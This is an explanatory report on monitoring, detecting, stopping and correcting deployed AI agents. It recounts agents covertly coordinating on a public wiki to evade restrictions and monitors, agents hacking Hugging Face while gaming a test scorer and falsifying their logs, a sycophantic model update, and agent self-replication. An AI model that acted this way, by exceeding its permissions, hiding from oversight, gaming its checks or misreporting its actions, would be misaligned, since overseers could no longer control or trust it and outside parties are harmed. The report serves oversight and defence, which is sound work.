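An unapproved change to the persona file should trigger an alarm even if the agent sounds the same, because the file shapes every later session and a program can detect the change with certainty. A change in how the agent treats its limits is also serious, for example if it starts describing a required approval as optional. Forgetting an instruction to "always verify before claiming success", one of Wang's examples of persona drift, is serious too because it could lead directly to a bad action.

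Hostility towards a particular person is weaker evidence that an agent will act harmfully, but it still justifies holding the agent's next public message for review. The angel and demon roles showed that the content of a persona is a better predictor of harm than its distance from the default.

An agent that starts stating a favourite programming language, making more jokes or writing longer answers has changed only in style, unless something else has changed as well. A sudden change of style might mean that someone has switched the model or edited a file, which is a good reason to check the settings but not to shut the agent down. Operators also shouldn't be reassured when an agent describes itself as careful.

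### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured a working agent's persona and then checked whether the agent went on to do harm. Researchers could use the copying method to do this. They could run agents in a sandbox with realistic opportunities for misconduct and question a copy of each agent every 50 steps while the original continues. They could then compare measurements taken before harmful acts with those from the same stage of harmless runs. The questions would need to cover hostility, honesty and respect for limits, because preferences such as a favourite programming language have little to do with these traits.

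A second part of the experiment could test whether the persona causes the harm. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs to score how a stored memory affects an agent's next action, including its choice of tool and inputs, and the consequences for security. Researchers could do the same with a persona file by starting two copies of an agent at the same point, with the same task and permissions, and changing only the persona in one. A third copy could receive an edit of equal length unrelated to character, like the unit conversions in ContextEcho.

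The persona readings would also have to improve on what a monitor could learn from actions alone. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each step looks safe on its own, but together they leak the passwords. A monitor that follows the sequence of actions might give an earlier and clearer warning than any change of tone.

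The experiment would need to be large. If 2% of ordinary runs and 4% of runs with a changed persona ended in harm, researchers would need about 1,100 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 of each. Using tasks that tempt agents to misbehave would reduce the number of runs needed, but the result might not hold for agents doing routine work such as sorting email.

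## Would anyone notice in time?

Every way of monitoring an agent depends on somebody noticing trouble early enough to act. The best evidence on whether people do comes from two cases in 2026 involving unreleased agents that OpenAI was training or testing internally. Trouble should have been easier to notice on OpenAI's own machines than on an operator's rented server. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI ran some of the tests without the safeguards it gives its customers.

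### The DseWiki message board

In May 2026, OpenAI agents started using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents appear to have been working on timed web-research tasks in which they were supposed to read the web but not write to it. The wiki's old software let them get around that limit. They shared answers, along with advice on getting past OpenAI's restrictions and hiding from human monitors.

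Most of the dates below come from Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first tried to edit wikis of this kind | Apparently nobody |
| 24 May | Agents made their first successful edits on DseWiki | Apparently nobody |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator began deleting the pages as spam | The moderator |
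| 16 June | A surge began, with about 13,000 edits in a week | The moderator |
| 19 June | Agents noticed the deletions and made backup pages | The moderator |
| 21–22 June | Visitors linked to OpenAI arrived, and the edits stopped | Probably some OpenAI staff |
| 1–2 July | Agents made a last burst of edits on a different topic | Unclear |
| Late August | Outside researchers found the pages | The researchers and some OpenAI officials |
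| 4 September | The researchers published their report | Everyone |

The moderator noticed within nine days of the first edit and reasonably guessed that it was spam. But a moderator can only delete pages. The agents responded by making copies whose names came last in the alphabet, because the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out, and the company hasn't said. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the edits stopped abruptly after the visits in June, and that the researchers concluded employees had probably found the wiki and shut the agents down. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people who say company officials learned of the incident weeks before 4 September. Both accounts could be true if the staff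 who acted in June didn't tell the officials.

Stan (2026) argues in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no monitoring system detected the agents. The June visits cast some doubt on this, although an employee could have come across the wiki by chance. Even if monitoring did detect the agents, OpenAI took four weeks to stop them, and their activity was extremely easy to spot. In one week of June, the wiki received 650 times as many edits as in the previous ten years. Any of the drift measurements described earlier would have raised an alarm, but nobody who could stop the agents seems to have been counting the wiki's edits.

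Published counts of the messages differ. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE about 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The first figure is a minimum, so all three can describe the same activity, especially if some people counted edits and others messages. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) mentions nearly 20,000 messages on "public websites", so that figure may include other sites.

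The researchers had only circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but anyone can choose such a name or rent such a server. The day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

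The July attack on Hugging Face did far more damage, and OpenAI's staff had several warnings before it. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. While looking for another way to pass, these agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

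OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored their work. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, points out in a letter to OpenAI that no agent alerted a human.

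OpenAI's technical report describes these warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using the board a month later |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
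| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of the package service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Responders stopped the test and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

People at OpenAI had noticed something wrong three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They mostly treated each warning as a separate technical fault. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise that the agents were coordinating, even though the responders on 27 June had already seen the message board. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff had received the information in their 97 emails, but nobody treated it as a reason to stop.

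### Finding the attack and finding the attacker

Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. It uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model they used.

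OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents responsible on its own machines and didn't know they had attacked anyone. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, which doesn't change the order of events.

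The link emerged while OpenAI was investigating the alarm of 19 July. That alarm concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI found passwords belonging to Hugging Face users and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its attacker had used them. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's records. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

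If the agents had behaved better on OpenAI's own network, the link might have taken much longer to find. A canary like those Chocron and colleagues propose could have helped, but only if Hugging Face had planted one where the agents would read it and OpenAI had searched the logs of its own tests as well as its customers' logs.

Even good detection was too slow. Over a weekend, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected them the following week, and OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

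### Records that the agents falsified

Investigators reconstructed all this from the agents' logs, which some of the agents had tried to alter. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. These false entries were small in scale, but they are still a bad sign, because METR's earlier catalogue of 44 incidents contained no agent that had effectively erased its logs.

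OpenAI gives a more reassuring account. It reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. The two accounts may concern different logs. If so, a monitor that keeps its own record outside the agent's reach would have recorded the real commands, while one that relies on the agent's transcript might have missed them.

The agents made much less effort to hide their reasoning, which openly described plans to deceive the automatic scorer. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the reasoning never named a human reviewer as the target. A monitor that read the reasoning would therefore have had plenty of evidence of these plans. OpenAI already monitored reasoning, but had focused more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research tests like this one.

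OpenAI now believes that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that, in early experiments, the instructions and software around its released products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems during the test. These results suggest that an agent hosted by OpenAI would be much safer than the ones in the test. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after it knew what to look for, and someone who hosts their own agent may have none of those safeguards. An earlier alert would also have helped only if people had responded to it better than they did to the alerts in June and July.

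OpenAI has changed its rules for that reason. It now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue even though they knew which agents had caused the alarm. Under the new rule, they would have had to justify that choice.

### When almost every alarm is false

A rule like this is practical only if it raises few false alarms. Misbehaviour was common in the ExploitGym tests, where OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 joined the message board. Suppose there were 30,000 agents, and a monitor caught 95% of those on the board while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would have raised 1,140 true alarms and 288 false ones, so about four in five alarms would have been correct.

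Released agents are much harder to monitor because most of them do nothing wrong. Suppose a model provider serves 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and uses the same monitor. It catches 95 of the harmful sessions but also flags 9,999 harmless ones (1% of 999,900). Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct, even though its error rates are the same as before.

If a person spent 20 minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 84 40-hour weeks. If the million sessions all took place in one day, seven alarms would arrive every minute. Pausing every flagged session that nobody had cleared within half an hour would interrupt thousands of innocent customers a day.

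The usual remedy is a second stage of review, in which a slower and more careful monitor examines only the flagged sessions. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and mistakenly confirms 2% of the false ones:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

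Reviewers now have to read about 286 sessions instead of 10,094. At 20 minutes each, reading the 286 takes less than two and a half weeks. A reviewer who finds real harm in nearly one case in three is also more likely to take the next case seriously.

The second stage can't recover the five harmful sessions that the first monitor missed, and it wrongly clears about nine more. It also adds delay, which matters when an intrusion takes only 13 hours. A provider can make the first monitor more sensitive to reduce the misses, because the second stage will remove most of the extra false alarms.

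A second stage helps more when the two monitors make different mistakes. If both are language models reading the same transcript, a falsified command could fool them both. Hugging Face's approach of combining signals partly avoids this problem if the signals come from different sources, such as network traffic and account activity. With two fully independent signals, each as accurate as the first monitor, about 90 of the harmful sessions and only about 100 of the harmless ones would trigger both. Real signals are never fully independent, so those figures are a best case.

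Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into this table, because the rate of harmful sessions is unknown, as the incident counts showed, and so is the accuracy of most monitors on agents that misbehave in new ways.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) provides some of the best outside evidence on a company's monitoring. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Some of its monitors read records after a model has acted, while other measures can block an action. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use, but it is less confident about stopping such harm among customers, where it calls success only "somewhat likely".

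The report also discloses oversight failures. Thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. This is weak reassurance, since limits on capability tend to disappear with the next model. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

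METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relies on what companies publish about their monitoring, including customers and most regulators, may therefore be too optimistic.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and prompted only minor changes. METR expects later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

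### Who has to be told

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection. The wiki incident became public only because outsiders found it, at least ten weeks after someone at OpenAI apparently did. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and would have known if OpenAI stayed silent, while DseWiki's moderator didn't know there was anything to announce.

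According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. If the 15 days ran from 22 June, they ended on 7 July. But the deadline may not have applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

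OpenAI said that the wiki incident resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. Gizmodo quotes its statement that it was "past time for us to define standards". That is fair, but OpenAI could have emailed the wiki's owner without a standard. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch and that the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

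A reporting rule has to settle other questions besides the deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven aspects of a reporting system's design, including its purpose and who submits reports. Deciding who should report is especially hard for a released agent, because the operator, the provider and the victim each see only part of what happened.

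Outside investigators can check a company's account if the company lets them in. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and saw about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much text that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and response from their review. Most of what is known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, although CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, helped validate the key findings. In the letter, Casar asks about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied those reports by early September.

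David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### What outsiders can find unaided

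The four researchers who found DseWiki, including Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale, had no such access. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the open web for traces of agents. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write to, and its answers included old wikis. They then rebuilt the deleted pages from DseWiki's edit history and published their data, so anyone can check their work.

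Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites, the first within hours of the report. Fortune (2026) mentions nearly 30 edits by agents on a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times, and exposed a user's access key in the process.

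This is impressive for a few people with no special access, and it means a company can't count on keeping such incidents quiet. But they could find only agents that wrote in public, and these agents were unusually easy to recognise because they posted in bulk and often included OpenAI's name in their own names. Volunteers would have nothing to search if an agent sent threatening emails from a private account.

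Public records of incidents also need checking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a register of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. It has at least two entries for the DseWiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Both years are wrong, and someone using the register to count incidents could count this one twice.

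## Can a released agent be stopped or corrected?

Someone who notices a misbehaving agent may want to stop it, correct it or undo the effects it has already had. Stopping an agent prevents further actions, while correcting it means changing its files, permissions or model so that it behaves acceptably when it runs again. MJ Rathbun's operator tried to correct the agent by telling it to act more professionally, and eventually stopped it by deleting its machine. Neither step undid the attack on Shambaugh, which people had already read.

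### Programs that spread by themselves

Programmers had to stop programs running on other people's machines long before language models existed. In 1971 Bob Thomas, at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and printed "I'M THE CREEPER : CATCH ME IF YOU CAN". Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself, and in 1972 he wrote Reaper, which crossed the network deleting Creeper. All of this was harmless. At most 28 machines could run Creeper, and the people in charge of them were taking part in the experiment.

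*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms that did useful computing on idle machines at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The network had more than 100 computers. Each worm had one segment on each machine it used, and the segments reported to one another. If a segment stopped reporting, the others found another idle machine and copied the program to it.

Researchers once left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted, so that it crashed every machine it reached and kept looking for more. They couldn't tell which machines were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms. But they had built in an emergency stop because they had worried about something like this. They used a special packet to send a stop command to every copy across the network, and this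 shut down the whole worm.

The packet left 100 crashed machines around the building and repaired nothing. Nobody could restart them over the network, so somebody had to walk to each one.

Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past set limits. It also kept a log, which they found invaluable for diagnosing failures. They identified one cause of runaway growth as a network fault that separated the two segments of a worm. Each segment treated the other as dead and started a replacement, so one worm became two. An agent instructed to keep a backup copy of itself running might multiply in the same way during an ordinary outage.

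The Morris worm had no reliable way to stop. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988, and within hours it had spread across the United States. Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, describes a mechanism that seems to have been meant to limit its numbers. When two copies met on one machine, they randomly chose one to exit. But one copy in seven skipped this step and became "immortal", and the copies chosen to exit kept working for some time first.

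Killing the copies of the worm on one machine did little good because other machines reinfected it. An administrator at the University of Utah cleared his department's main computer, and 21 minutes later new copies had overloaded it again. Disconnecting machines also delayed help. That night, a Harvard programmer posted advice on blocking the worm, but it arrived almost two days late because a gateway on its route had been shut down to fight the worm.

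Teams at Berkeley and MIT took the worm apart and distributed patches for the flaws it used. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that this removed the worm from most computers within 48 to 72 hours.

An operator should have a stop control outside the agent and test it before release. Shoch and Hupp could stop their worm with one packet because they had built in a way to do so beforehand. Morris had no way to add a stop command to copies already running on strangers' machines. The limit he had built didn't work, which a trial on a few isolated machines would probably have revealed. While Summer Yue's agent was deleting her email, she discovered that she couldn't stop it from her phone. On the open internet, a stop command also needs protection against misuse, or anyone who learned it could switch off other people's agents.

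### Withdrawing a hosted model

A company that hosts a model can replace it for everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT was then mainly a chatbot, but the company would withdraw a hosted agent's persona in much the same way.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release and withdrawal of an update that made a model flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted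 to keep the service stable.

The faulty persona was in use for about five days, and recognising the fault took longer than removing it. The product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had also missed chances to catch the fault before release. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and a trial that measured whether users liked the model was badly suited to detecting flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped to cause the flattery.

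Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the update's sycophancy clearly went against the company's specification, which has a section on avoiding it. So OpenAI had described the persona it wanted but hadn't tested the update for sycophancy. It has since promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

The rollback was possible only because OpenAI still had the earlier version. The rollback couldn't undo anything that users had done in the meantime. If the model had encouraged someone to quit a job, restoring the old version wouldn't have got the job back.

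### Cutting off a rented model

If an operator hosts the agent and rents the model, the model's provider can stop most of the agent's activity by closing the account, but this doesn't correct the agent. Its files remain on the operator's machine, so if the operator connects another model, the agent resumes with whatever caused the trouble.

Moving an agent to another model or machine takes very little effort. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 KB. The operator holds these files, and even 1 MB of text would take only about a second to upload on a slow home connection. A large model's parameters, which the provider controls, might take up 1 TB and need more than nine days to upload on the same connection.

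A persona may also survive a change of model. In *Persona self replication experiment*, researchers trained a persona into GPT-4o and had it direct its own transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o, then to the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. The original had trouble telling the copy from itself. This is a weak test because models describe their own behaviour poorly, but it suggests that withdrawing one model may not end a persona.

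Rotating between providers makes a cut-off even less effective. Suppose each provider closes an account after ten flagged calls. An agent that uses one provider can make ten such calls, but an agent that rotates evenly among three can make 28 before the first account closes, and it still has two models left. Providers could reduce the problem by sharing information about flagged accounts, but they would first have to recognise that accounts under different names belong to the same operator.

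Providers could instead try to detect and refuse calls from a particular agent program. This would also cut off the program's well-behaved users, and *Personality self-replicators* warns that an agent might disguise its calls.

### When the model runs on the operator's own hardware

No provider can cut off an open-weight model that runs on the operator's hardware. The operator can still turn off the machine, which is probably enough for most hobbyists' agents. If the operator refuses or has disappeared, the remaining options are to go through the company that hosts the machine, the payment service or the websites the agent visits.

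A hosting company can shut down a rented server once it knows the agent is running there. *Personality self-replicators* suggests that hosting companies watch for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, but this wouldn't reveal an agent whose model runs on the same server. If the machine is in the operator's home, there is no hosting company, but an internet provider could disconnect it.

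A card company can block the card that pays for an agent's server. Cryptocurrency is harder to block because whoever has the key controls the money. A website can remove an agent only from its own pages.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how these controls would weaken if agents became able to support themselves:

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
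|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with money and accounts that an operator supplies | End the program or revoke its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Shut down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its own methods when platforms block it | No single organisation can easily do it |

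Most agents today depend on an operator's money and accounts, which puts them at level 1. To reach level 2, an agent has to earn enough to cover the cost of its model, tools, servers and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts and, from a different system, a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. The first agent's income would just about cover the cost of that model. In April 2026 they still saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, but agents have improved since then, so this may be out of date.

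Developers' desire for profit could help keep some of these agents under control. Qu and colleagues expect developers will at first want a share of what the copies earn, perhaps through a single wallet that all the copies use. A developer who can withdraw money from that wallet can also empty it, leaving the copies without funds.

### What a correction requires

Suppose an agent has gradually started sending angry complaints to suppliers without asking, because it once noted that its owner dislikes interruptions. The owner has stopped it and wants to use it again. A thorough correction would go roughly like this:

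1. Copy the agent's files and logs before changing anything, so that someone can work out what happened.
2. Cancel its passwords and keys, then issue new ones with narrower permissions. The agent may have saved an old password in a note or a script, and cancelling it makes every copy useless.
3. Delete its scheduled tasks and standing orders, which could otherwise set off the same behaviour again.
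4. Restore its persona file, operating rules, memory and skills from versions saved before the fault appeared.
5. Test whether the fault has gone.

Restoring the persona file alone would not fix the agent, because the fault is in its memory and rules. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw agents also install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn. An operator has to check all of these changes. The saved versions should also be kept where the agent can't edit them.

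The operator may not know when the fault began. With 30 daily versions, they could test the one from day 15 to see whether the fault had appeared by then. Halving the range each time finds the first faulty version in five tests, provided the fault stayed once it had appeared. Going back to an old memory also loses useful facts from the days since, such as a supplier's new address, so the operator may want to copy some back by hand.

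If the provider has retired the model that an agent used, the operator can't fully restore the agent, because its old files may produce different behaviour with a new model. An operator who uses an open-weight model can keep the exact version, which is one of the few ways a local model makes control easier.

The final test should recreate the situation that led to the fault, in a sandbox, and examine what the agent does. It isn't enough to ask the agent about itself, since ContextEcho's anchor restored models' descriptions of themselves far more than it improved their work. One good run proves little either. If a fault still occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is:

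chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

An operator needs 14 test runs to bring the chance of missing a fault below 5% if the fault appears in 20% of runs, and about 300 if it appears in only 1%.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. To repair the damage, the owner has to go through the log and deal with each action separately. They can restore a deleted file if they have a backup, and they may be able to recover a payment. They can't unsend an angry email to a supplier, so the best they can do is apologise.

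### Agents without an owner

Someone has to carry out a correction, but the person responsible for an agent may change jobs, lose interest or die. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and access to company systems, and that their triggers may be unsecured. For example, an employee might set up an agent to answer messages sent to a shared address, then leave the company. A stranger who writes to that address a year later could still trigger the agent.

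A company can deal with abandoned agents by keeping a list of its agents, each with a named owner, and cancelling an agent's credentials if nobody renews them. A hobbyist has no such system, but the agent will probably stop when its prepaid credit runs out or the owner's payment card expires.

An agent that pays for its own server could keep running without its owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine one that finds funding and causes harm years after its owner has died. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Under maritime law, a court can "arrest" the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or order the arrest of its software.

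Seizing an agent's money could compensate a victim and stop the agent if it has to pay for its server. But an agent could be harder to seize than a ship, because its files may be on several machines at once, and its wallet may be empty or out of the court's reach. The court would still depend on hosting companies to carry out its order, although they may act more readily on it than on a stranger's complaint.

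Some people may want to create ownerless agents. *Personality self-replicators* mentions a developer who was keen to release agents that copy themselves. It also describes Moltbunker, which advertised a network where agents could run without any company in charge but was probably a cryptocurrency scam.

### Can agents copy themselves?

Shutting down a machine ends an agent only if there are no copies elsewhere. An agent's text files are easy to copy, but the copy still depends on somebody else to serve the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more strictly, as an agent copying itself to other machines without human supervision, including its model's parameters, its program and everything needed to run them.

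Older tests left it unclear whether agents could copy themselves to other computers without human help. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the separate steps with a set of tasks called RepliBench, but not the whole process. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, called the evidence "speculative" because the two studies they found pointed in opposite directions. Their review came out in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that models couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

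Three months later, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the research group Palisade reported agents that completed the whole process by breaking into computers in a test environment, with no need to rent any. Palisade's announcement of the paper gives these success rates:

| Model running the agent | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
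| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |

*AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, in The Decoder, reports that the best success rate at this rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The Claude and GPT agents copied the parameters of an open-weight Qwen model, not their own, so each new copy had the original agent's program and instructions but ran on a different model. This is still a problem for anyone trying to stop an agent, because one that starts on a provider's model could leave behind copies that no provider can cut off.

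An agent that can copy itself won't necessarily do so unprompted. Palisade's researchers write that current systems may not have a lasting motivation to replicate. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals deliberately using such agents. METR also judged that keeping copies running despite a determined effort to find them and shut them down was well beyond the abilities agents had shown.

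The latest results suggest that survival could become easier for rogue agents. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in Anthropic's simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with only 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Soon after that, copies might be able to spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes.

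Zhou and Freeman expect such copies to spread slowly, doubling in number over a period of days. If the number doubled every four days, 100 copies would become about 119 after one day, and people would have to remove about 16% of the copies every day to stop the total from growing. They also couldn't ask a model provider, hosting company or bank to cut the agent off, because an agent on a stranger's TV box needs none of them. As with the Morris worm, the lasting fix would be to patch the devices. Many cheap devices get few updates after sale, so the owner might have to notice the problem and unplug the box.
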